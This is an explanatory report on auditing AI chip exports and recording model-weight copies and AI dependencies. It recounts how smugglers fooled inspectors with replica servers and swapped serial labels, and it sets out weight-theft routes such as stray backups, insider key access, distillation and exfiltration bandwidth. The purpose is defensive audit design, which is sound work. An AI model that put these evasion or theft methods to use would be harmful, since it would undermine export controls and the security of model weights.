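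Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were in the right places. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. That could still leave a sizeable cluster unaccounted for, since 1 per cent of the 136,000 GPUs is 1,360. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number of GPUs in storage matched the number outstanding, although a match could account for the remainder.

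Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says that inspections and reviews by Nvidia and by the US and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of them, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. This reassurance is limited, because inspectors who find thousands of chips in a building can't tell whether any are missing unless they know how many there should be.

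The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to the company (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against the company in their joint statement in November 2026 (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It cited a significant risk of involvement in diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion took place.

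A senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times that police searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official also said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. All of this comes from one unnamed person. Even if the account of the search is right, the empty racks show only that the chips were not at that site on that day. They would be stronger evidence if a record placed particular chips there.

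On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The company did not disclose how many it owned, which models they were, or what US inspectors had examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The census could resolve the case if the firm starts from the suppliers' delivery records and looks for every serial number listed there. If the firm only counts what is on Megaspeed's premises, it will repeat Nvidia's exercise and leave the 50,000 unexplained.

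| Claim | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs | Customs records, reported by Bloomberg | Documented |
| Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 | Bloomberg's report | Reported; Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all |
| An Indonesian site had racks but no GPUs | One unnamed official | Unconfirmed |
| Megaspeed's chips went to China | Suspicions of US and Indonesian officials | Alleged; Megaspeed denies it, and Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that its hardware left Malaysia |

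### Serial numbers in loan filings

An auditor can also start from a machine found in the wrong place and trace it back to its buyer. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack containing 72 Blackwell chips, in Chinese regulatory filings. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the model and the manufacturer, Taiwan's Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

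Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer or give the date of sale. Three days after Bloomberg's report, it said it had traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had legally received it as a sample in late 2025 and later took smaller deliveries. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations, and had asked the customer to explain, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). It did not publicly name the customer.

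A newspaper investigation used the same method on a larger scale. It matched serial numbers in Chinese financial filings with manufacturers' online records and found nearly 400 servers at three companies with reported links to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, or her family (IBTimes UK's *400 Restricted NVIDIA Servers Found at Firms Linked to Jensen Huang's Ex-Lover*). Most had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell chips.

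These servers account for little of Megaspeed's balance. At eight chips each, 400 servers would hold 3,200 chips, about 6% of the 50,000. Nobody has shown that they came from Megaspeed. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the GB300 rack to Shanghai, although Shuoyao describes itself as a Megaspeed service provider. The servers could have come from other sources. Singaporean prosecutors, for example, have brought charges over two companies' purchases of 917 servers from another supplier.

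Loan filings cover only equipment that a borrower has pledged, and they sometimes omit serial numbers. Another company at the Shanghai site, for example, listed 32 H200 servers without them. Even when a filing includes a serial number, it is only the borrower's claim, and a dishonest borrower could copy one from a server elsewhere. Someone should also look for the GB300 rack at its Malaysian buyer's site. If a rack with the same number is there, at least one of the two is mislabeled.

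Outsiders can also sometimes detect chips while they are running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips in China Telecom's network using data from Nvidia's monitoring software, which outsiders can sometimes read without a password. Lava couldn't say where the machines were. Nvidia didn't deny the finding.

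### Replica servers with real labels

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to send its servers to China. One is a co-founder, one managed the company's office in Taiwan, and one is an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, whose allegations no court has yet tested.

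Prosecutors say that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Company-1 is based in Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), and appears to have no connection with Megaspeed.

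Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The two Supermicro insiders allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and one arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had room for the machines.

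The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers and used them to deceive Supermicro's auditors, including in August 2025. According to the indictment, as reported by the US broadcaster KEYT, one auditor was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while the broker sent photos and videos of the replicas.

Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, the broker and another man allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them between the replicas and their boxes. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it does not show that the inspectors were fooled.

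Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating with the investigation, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026). Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". The arrests give that claim some support, but by then Company-1 had already bought about $2.5 billion of servers.

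The auditors had some warning that labels could mislead them. Around the end of 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* cites an unnamed person close to Supermicro who said that smugglers expecting a check copied serial numbers from the real servers and attached them to others. Five smugglers said the recent checks had not caught them.

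Electricity use would have been a useful check on whether Company-1 was running the servers it had bought. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Running them all would take about 140 megawatts, which is far more than a warehouse uses and would show up on an electricity bill. If Company-1 had said the servers were still in storage, the auditors could have asked why it was buying another $510 million worth in three weeks.

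Finding a discrepancy doesn't help if the people told about it want the sale. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over B300 servers that the trading firm Flying Tiger Tech had bought from Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary. Orders of eight or more servers triggered a site inspection, so in September 2025 inspectors visited the data centre where Flying Tiger claimed it would install 130 servers, which would need at least 2 megawatts. The site didn't have enough racks, power or bandwidth, yet Supermicro approved the sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. A sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan allegedly told headquarters that the inspection was complete. The inspectors' measurements should have gone to someone who could stop the order and earned nothing from it.

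### How many machines to check

An auditor doesn't need to examine a whole fleet to find out that a large part of it is missing. If the auditor picks units at random:

chance of finding at least one missing unit = 1 − (1 − share missing)^number of draws

If 5% of units are missing, 59 random draws will find at least one missing unit with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 land on units that are present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The same calculation applies to re-running parts of a training transcript.

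| Share missing | Draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 37% of Megaspeed's imports really had been missing, checking seven randomly chosen serial numbers would probably have revealed a problem. Estimating how much was missing would require a larger sample.

The number of machines an inspector must sample depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, unless the sample is a large part of it. An export-control agency can therefore detect large losses with few checks. Sampling is much less useful for finding a small, fixed number of machines. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, two ordinary servers are enough to reach the limit for undeclared clusters. If two servers were missing from a fleet of 12,500, an inspector would have to check about 9,700 to have a 95% chance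 of finding at least one of them.

Even if all 59 sampled units are present, the auditor can only be 95% confident that less than 5% of the fleet is missing. In a fleet as large as the one recorded on Megaspeed's books, that could still be almost 6,800 chips. If the auditor checked 299 units and found them all, the limit would fall to about 1,360.

The arithmetic works only if the auditor picks units from the purchase record. An auditor who picked GPUs from Megaspeed's shelves would have found none missing, because missing chips aren't on the shelves. The record should be a list from the chipmaker or server maker with the serial number of every unit delivered. Governments often don't have such a list. The Rakyat Post reported that on 30 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them.

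Starting from the list finds ghost records, which are entries for machines that aren't there. Picking some machines from the floor and looking them up in the inventory is still worthwhile because it finds machines with no record, such as chips that a developer never registered.

The auditor should also count any sampled unit that the owner can't produce as missing until the auditor has seen it or has independent evidence of where it went, such as the vendor's repair record. An owner may say that a server is at another site or under repair and offer the one beside it instead, but accepting the substitute removes a possibly missing unit from the sample.

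### Proving that a machine works

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a missing unit when one comes up. If the check catches only some of the fakes, the effective share is smaller:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share missing × share of fakes the check catches)^number of draws

If 5% of units are fakes and the check catches half of them, the auditor needs 119 draws for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 59 if the check caught every fake. If the check consists of reading labels, and every replica carries a genuine label, the chance of finding a replica is zero, however large the sample. The auditors in the Supermicro case could have read thousands of serial numbers and found nothing wrong.

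A proper check therefore has to make the machine do something that only the real one can do. The auditor could:

1. choose the serial numbers and go to each machine in person
2. disconnect the machine from outside networks and switch it on
3. compare the number on the label with the numbers the server and its chips report
4. have every chip answer an attestation challenge
5. run a short calculation on all the chips at once and time it

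If the machine stayed connected, a replica could pass by using a cheap computer to forward the challenge to the real chip in China and return its answer. The timed calculation catches a server that has lost some of its chips or has cheaper ones than those listed on its label. If the auditor tests the machines one at a time, staff could move a working server from one position to the next. It is safer to test nearby machines together or put a tamper-evident seal on each one that passes.

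Servers still in boxes are harder to test because a warehouse rarely has the power or cooling to run them. A letter on Senator Cotton's website cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips in boxes at a Malaysian data centre linked to Megaspeed. When auditors come across boxed servers, they can open a random selection, which would reveal an empty case but might not reveal a good replica. They can also take a few to a test bench, keeping them in sight throughout. If the owner won't allow that, the auditors should record the boxes as "seen but not tested" and leave them out of the verified total.

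### Regular and surprise inspections

A successful test shows only that the machine was there that day. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used Blackwell chips that had passed inspection in data centres abroad before someone dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. If that is right, the inspections may have been accurate, but inspectors did not return to check that the machines were still there.

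An owner who knows when inspections will happen can move chips between them. If the auditor comes every January, an owner who ships chips in February has eleven months before the next count. Rehman makes this objection to the audits in the Chip Security Act, whose wording doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner with several sites could also move the same working servers from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors.

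Surprise visits can, by chance, leave a site unchecked for a long time. If an auditor has a one-in-twelve chance of visiting in any month, which averages one visit a year, an owner who ships the chips out has a 23% chance of a visit within three months and a 35% chance of none for a whole year. Raising the monthly chance to one in three, or four visits a year on average, increases the chance of a visit within three months to 70% and cuts the chance of none for a year to below 1%.

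It makes sense to combine scheduled counts with surprise visits, as the IAEA does. A scheduled count of the whole fleet limits how long a loss can go unnoticed and gives the owner time to gather repair and shipping documents. Surprise visits between counts can be small, checking perhaps 59 units each, because their main purpose is to make it risky to move anything. The IAEA usually gives a day's or a week's notice of routine inspections, depending on the material, but its model agreement lets it make some of them without notice.

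The acceptable notice period depends on what an owner could do in that time. With a week's notice, two men with a hair dryer can relabel many replica servers. The auditor should also keep the sample secret until arrival, even when the date of the visit is public. An owner who receives the 59 serial numbers in advance needs to borrow or buy back only those 59 servers, and can leave thousands of others in China.

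The right to make surprise visits has to be established in advance. A supplier can write it into the sales contract, but the chips may be in a third company's data centre, and the supplier would then need that company's agreement too. Government inspectors working abroad usually depend on the host country. A rule giving them access within 24 hours is of little use if the local authorities take a month to approve the trip.

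Camera recordings can cover some of the time between visits. According to prosecutors, surveillance cameras filmed the men preparing the replicas for the Commerce inspection. An auditor entitled to watch any days they chose from the site's previous month of recordings could have caught the men without testing any servers.

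## Recording every copy of a model's weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by looking for something missing, as they could with a stolen server. Almost all copies come from ordinary work, and a developer that doesn't know how many copies its own staff and software make is unlikely to notice an extra one.

### Where copies come from

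A developer's staff make copies when they save checkpoints and when they study, fine-tune or compress the finished model. To serve customers, the developer sends the model to each cloud region it uses. Every server there loads the weights into its chips' memory and often keeps another copy on a local drive so it can restart quickly. Some customers run the model at their own sites. Backups and retired models add to the total.

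Forgotten copies of a model's weights are often the easiest to steal. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including finding a second copy that is less secure than the main one. That copy might be a backup, a leftover checkpoint or a copy that a researcher meant to keep for a day. Other kinds of data have been stolen this way. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups outside its production systems, and a thief took a laptop onto which a US government employee had copied the records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

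A list of products is a poor starting point for finding copies of weights, because some models never become products. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model it had no plans to release externally (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Two products can also share the same weights. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. A register organised by product name would list those weights twice, so each distinct set of weights needs its own identifier.

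### Counting the copies of one model

An imaginary model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, has a file size of 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight B200 chips has 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, enough for the weights and some working data. Its developer runs 400 of these servers, 100 in each of four cloud regions, and each server runs one replica (a complete working copy of the model). The other numbers in the table are also assumptions.

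| Place | Copies | How to list them |
|---|---|---|
| Master file | 1 | Singly |
| Backups | 2 | Singly |
| Storage in the cloud regions | 4 | Singly |
| Servers' chip memory | 400 | One group per region |
| Servers' local drives | 400 | In the same groups |
| Late checkpoints | 20 | Singly |
| Research copies | 10 | Singly |
| Compressed versions | 5 | Singly |
| Customers' own sites | 3 | Singly |
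| Total | 845 | 45 single entries and 4 groups |

Copies can share an entry if they have the same weights, region, encryption key and access rules, and if software creates and deletes them. The serving copies meet this test. Their number may change every hour with demand, so individual entries would quickly go out of date. The group entry should give the expected number of servers and name the system that lists them. If that system lists 100 servers but the storage log shows that 101 have downloaded the weights, someone has to find the unlisted server. A server that leaves the group for repair needs its own entry until a technician has wiped its drives.

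The true number of copies is higher than 845. Cloud storage usually keeps several physical copies of a file in case a drive fails. The developer can list these as one copy if the provider agrees to delete them all at the same time. A customer's site may also hold copies on many servers, but the developer may know only that the customer has the file.

Larger models don't fit on one server, so each machine holds only some of the weights. Those partial copies belong in the register too. RAND warns that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of some models' weights.

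Public inventories are much less detailed. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report groups most of its models into categories such as legacy, internal and fine-tuned models, and names the services that offer them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. That is enough for a risk assessment, which may be able to cover many small models in a single line, but it doesn't show how many copies exist or where they are.

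### Reducing the number of places

A register is easier to keep if fewer people can add to it. RAND recommends gathering all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. Its study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it requires for copies |
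|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights stay inside the organisation, and it logs access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights are only on servers; the developer blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central locations; several people approve each new full copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
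| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

At SL3, no more than 20 people can make copies, and a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer, must be among those who approve each copy. The developer in the example could still run 400 replicas, but its researchers couldn't make ten copies for themselves. Most would use software that runs the model without letting them read the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have access to weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

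Later guidance from RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, with controls on who can use it. A developer that followed this literally could leave out its checkpoints and research copies, the ones it is most likely to lose track of. The guidance also recommends regular backups, partly to protect against theft. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

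In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since described an SL5 site that developers could build with proven technology to run finished models. The site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most serving copies of a commercial model would therefore have to stay at less secure sites.

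### What an entry contains

This is a possible entry for one of the five compressed versions:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hash | The file's SHA-256 value |
| Signature | Valid, made with the developer's release key |
| Parent | Hash of the full-size model, compressed to half a byte per weight |
| Location | Region 2, research cluster, server 14 |
| Key holder | Research security team |
| Permitted uses | Speed tests until 31 March 2027 |
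| Transfers | From regional storage on 4 January 2027, with the names of the requester and approver |
| Deletion | Due on 31 March 2027 |

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the full-size model takes about 17 minutes, so software can check the hash whenever a copy arrives.

Encrypting a model's file, converting it to another format or splitting it differently can change the file's hash without changing the model. The register therefore needs the hash of the unencrypted original and of every approved encrypted or converted file.

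A search for known hashes finds exact copies but misses altered ones, so the security team should also look for very large files and compare a sample of the numbers in them with the original weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles the original.

Copies in chip memory are harder to check because the serving software arranges the weights in its own way across the chips. A server can check the file's hash before loading it, but someone could change the weights afterwards. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype to check whether the outputs of its production servers come from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that a server is running the wrong model, but it couldn't find another copy elsewhere.

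A digital signature, made with the developer's private key, shows that the developer approved the file. Without a signature, an intruder who replaced the model could also replace the hash stored beside it. RAND's later guidance recommends both hashes and signatures for detecting unauthorised changes. But a signature can't show that whoever holds a copy is authorised to have it, because a stolen copy has the same valid signature as the original. An attacker who steals the signing key can also sign a model they have tampered with.

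### Linking a copy to its parent

The parent field lists the source model's hash and the changes made to produce the copy. A model made by merging two others has two parents. Some fine-tuning produces only an adapter, a small file of changes that must be used with the original weights, so the register has to link the adapter to those weights.

If someone finds a fault in a model, the developer can follow these links to every version made from it. But if a researcher fine-tuned the model without recording it as the new version's parent, and colleagues then made 12 more versions from that one, a search starting from the original would miss all 13 because of one missing link.

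Ideally, the compression or fine-tuning software records each new version's parent automatically. An auditor can check a compressed version by compressing the parent again with the same software and settings, which should normally give the same file. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, so the auditor would need a full transcript of the training.

Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, leaves no such trail in the weights. The new model may behave much like the original without sharing any of its weights. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model. A developer can record its own distilled models as descendants, but it has to look for signs of distillation by others in its customer traffic. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the new model at high-risk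 tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

### Locations, keys and permitted uses

The developer should record each copy's location as specifically as it can. For its own servers, that means the building, machine and drive. For a cloud copy, it may know only the provider, region and storage account, so the contract has to require the provider to identify the machines after an incident. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures lists its requirements for outside partners that host its models, including integrity checks, audit logs and approval before anyone gets access.

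Developers usually encrypt stored weights, so a thief also needs the key. The key-holder field should include everyone who can get the key in an emergency. RAND's interviewees warned that some engineers and legal staff may have emergency access to all the relevant keys, which lets them bypass most other protections.

Encryption protects a stored copy, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip generates the key, keeps it and runs only approved code. Confidential computing is vulnerable to the same physical attacks as attestation.

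The permitted-uses field records how the holder has agreed to use a copy. Someone still has to check whether the holder complies, which may be impossible at a customer's site. Anthropic's February 2026 report states that its Claude Gov models run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds and that the company did not monitor how people used them. A register entry could list the permitted uses for those copies, but Anthropic had no usage records of its own to check against that list.

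### Logging transfers

A transfer should create the new entry before any data moves. The log should record the source, destination, size and hash, the reason for the copy, and the people who requested and approved it. The entry stays "in transit" until the recipient computes the hash and confirms that it matches. If the transfer fails halfway, someone has to confirm that the incomplete file has been deleted.

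Anthropic's May 2025 report describes a similar approval process for access to weights. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. An approved session might still last long enough for someone to make several copies, so the register should also record each one.

A log can stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic turned off the filters that block biological misuse for traffic from its data-labelling vendors. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is. A transfer log could fail in the same way, so the security team can make a harmless test copy every week and check that the log records it.

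### Deleting some copies and keeping others

Deleting a file often removes only its listing from the drive, and the data stays there until something overwrites it. Backups may also contain the file. A technician can wipe or shred the drive, or destroy the encryption key so that nobody can read the file. Destroying the key is the fastest way to make many backups unreadable, but it fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the file.

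The register should distinguish "verified deleted" from "reported deleted". Staff can verify deletion on the company's own drives by recording the serial number, method and date, with a witness. A customer can send a signed certificate, but that doesn't prove nobody there made another copy first. RAND found several cases of companies throwing away drives without properly destroying the data on them. The register should keep the entry after deletion, because an old copy may turn up later.

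In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. From November 2025, it also applied this to models in significant internal use. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything they had seen from other AI labs.

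The February 2026 Risk Report lists 19 Claude models, with two of the entries covering more than one version. Keeping a master file and two backups for each of the 19 would take 57 files, and the number grows with every release. According to the report, some of the older models still need the same level of protection as Anthropic's newest.

A promise to preserve a model's weights is easier to verify than a deletion, because one intact copy with the right hash is enough. Someone should check the hash at least once a year, since drives decay, and occasionally load the model to confirm that the decryption key and software still work. The inventory entry should also name who would take over the weights if the company closed.

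The label "retired" doesn't show whether copies of a model still exist or are in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A register that moved retired models to an archive list would have left out the servers still running Opus 3. It's better for the register to have separate fields for whether customers can use a model and whether copies of it exist.

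### Copies that nobody authorised

Even a complete list of authorised copies can't show that no other copy exists. The developer can search its own systems for unlisted files, but not a thief's. After a suspected theft, it can honestly report only where and how it searched and what it found.

Comparing the amount of data leaving a storage network with the logged transfers is a useful additional check. If 12 terabytes left in a month and logged transfers account for 11.2, the remaining 0.8 terabytes would be enough for a compressed copy of the example model, which takes up 0.5. This check won't detect a drive that someone carried out of the building, or a theft from a customer's site.

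Limiting outgoing data gives the security team more time to notice a theft. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the full 1,000-gigabyte file in about 13 minutes. In RAND's example, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so extracting the compressed file would take about 143 years.

Researchers need more than that, so RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte each for perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could extract the compressed model in ten months. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size, which would reduce the time to two months or less. The accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of this model's size, but RAND suggests a total limit of less than 1%. These allowances would therefore suit a much larger model, or a developer with far fewer accounts. Some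 of RAND's interviewees thought such limits were very effective, while others thought they did little except obstruct legitimate work.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It expected to eventually lower them enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to extract the weights before being noticed.

Decoys may also help, though many experts doubt that they work. At SL3, RAND recommends leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to access, with an alarm on the file. A developer that uses a decoy has to keep it off the main register, because an intruder who read the register would know to avoid it. However, the people who search for stray copies have to know which file is the fake.

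These methods work best against outsiders and careless staff. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that its protections do not aim to stop state hackers with new methods of attack or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Those insiders are also best placed to make an unlisted copy. In August the company wrote that no frontier developer could yet defend against such attackers, according to ai.rud.is. It also expected theft to get harder to prevent as it added computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

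### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep a full list of copies. Its register should record the date, licence, hash, signature and official download sites, and mark the model as released. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. Users still need the hash and signature to check that nobody has tampered with the file they downloaded. The developer also has to keep tracking versions it didn't publish, such as checkpoints from before it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

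A leak has the same effect without the developer's consent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites cases involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Download figures are a poor measure of how many copies exist. A company may download a model once and install it on 1,000 servers, while an automated test may download it again every day. Removing the file from a hosting site does not delete existing copies elsewhere.

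Hosting sites keep some information about lineage. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, uploaders can name the model they started from and state whether they fine-tuned, compressed or merged it. A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model can use these links to look for public versions that may share it. The links depend on what uploaders choose to enter, and they don't cover versions that companies keep private.

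An organisation that downloads an open model has to start its own register. The first entry should include the hash, the source and the date, so that staff can tell which version they have. DoorDash, for example, would need such an entry for any copy of Kimi K2.6 it runs on its own servers. If DoorDash only sends requests to another company's copy, the model belongs in DoorDash's list of dependent systems.

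### Protecting the register itself

A full register would help a thief choose the least protected copy and identify employees to bribe or threaten. The developer can reduce this risk by splitting up the register. Many engineers need to look up hashes and parents, but only a small security team needs the exact locations, and a different team can keep the list of key holders. The system should log every search and raise an alarm if someone tries to export a large part of the register. The security team also needs an encrypted offline copy of the register, since an attack might make the main one unavailable when the team most needs it.

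Anthropic withholds parts of its security documents from the public for similar reasons. It gives the full version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. That audience is reasonable for a list of goals but far too large for a list of where the weights are. The roadmap includes a target of keeping central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and those records will need tighter access rules if they include the locations of weights.

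Secrecy also makes the controls harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's August 2026 report listed ten measures for protecting weights but withheld caveats about six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. An auditor could get better evidence without taking the register away. In a secure room at the company, they could pick entries at random, watch staff compute each file's hash, and search a few randomly chosen servers for copies that aren't on the list. The auditor could then publish the number of entries checked and errors found without revealing any locations.

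## Tracing the systems that depend on a model

A register of weights lists the copies of a model but not the people and programs that use it. Someone who relies on a model may be several companies away from its developer and know it only as a feature of another product. A dependency record has to show both what a system uses and what else uses each component. Most organisations can list only what a system uses, because whoever builds or buys it has a reason to record its parts. When a developer withdraws a model, its customers need to know which systems use it.

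### Following the links both ways

An imaginary insurer depends on a model called M, which is available on two cloud platforms, A and B. A vendor sells the insurer a document-search tool that sends requests to M through platform A. The insurer has also fine-tuned M on old claims and runs the resulting model, Claims-1, on platform B. Its claims agent, a program that handles a claim through several steps by itself, uses both Claims-1 and the search tool.

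| Item | Uses | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| M | | Platform A, platform B, Claims-1 |
| Platform A | M | Search tool |
| Platform B | M, Claims-1 | Claims agent |
| Claims-1 | M | Platform B |
| Search tool | Platform A | Claims agent |
| Claims agent | Platform B, search tool | Claims staff |

An ordinary record has only the first two columns. If the developer withdraws M and the insurer searches the "Uses" column for its name, it finds the two platforms and Claims-1, but not the search tool or the agent, which are the systems its staff would miss. To find those, it has to search again for each item it has just found, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

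Software can do this in seconds if all the records are in one place and use the same name for the same thing. But the search tool's record belongs to the vendor, and each platform may sell M under its own product code. The insurer therefore needs to ask the vendor for its record, agree on one identifier for M, and fill in the third column before anything goes wrong.

When some links are missing from the records, staff are more likely to miss systems that are further from M. If they have recorded 90% of all links, the gaps are random, and only one route connects a system to M, they will find that system 81% of the time when it is two links away, as the search tool is, and 73% of the time when it is three links away.

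The effect on each system also depends on the event. If only platform A drops M, the search tool stops and the agent loses its document search, but Claims-1 keeps running. If someone finds a fault in M, Claims-1 probably has it too. If a thief copies M's weights, every system keeps working but becomes easier to attack. For each link, it helps to record whether the dependent system would stop, get worse or switch to something else.

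### What an SBOM for AI contains

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, a machine-readable AI bill of materials, and sorted them into seven clusters. The group brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies and works with the European Commission.

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when and with what tool; a signature; which components include or derive from which |
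| System-level properties | 9 | The system's producer, version and components; how data moves through it, including to outside APIs |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, licence, training methods, limitations and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
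| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and measures such as uptime |

The group states that the elements are voluntary and create no requirements, standards or legislation. A customer who wants this information therefore has to ask for it in a contract. It also warns that an SBOM for AI doesn't protect anything by itself. Someone has to connect the SBOM to tools that compare the listed components with newly reported vulnerabilities.

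AI systems also contain ordinary software, so the G7 elements supplement the general ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in more than a dozen other countries updated the general list in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The list has 17 data fields, which cover the SBOM itself and each component's name, version, producer, hash and dependencies. CISA added no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance.

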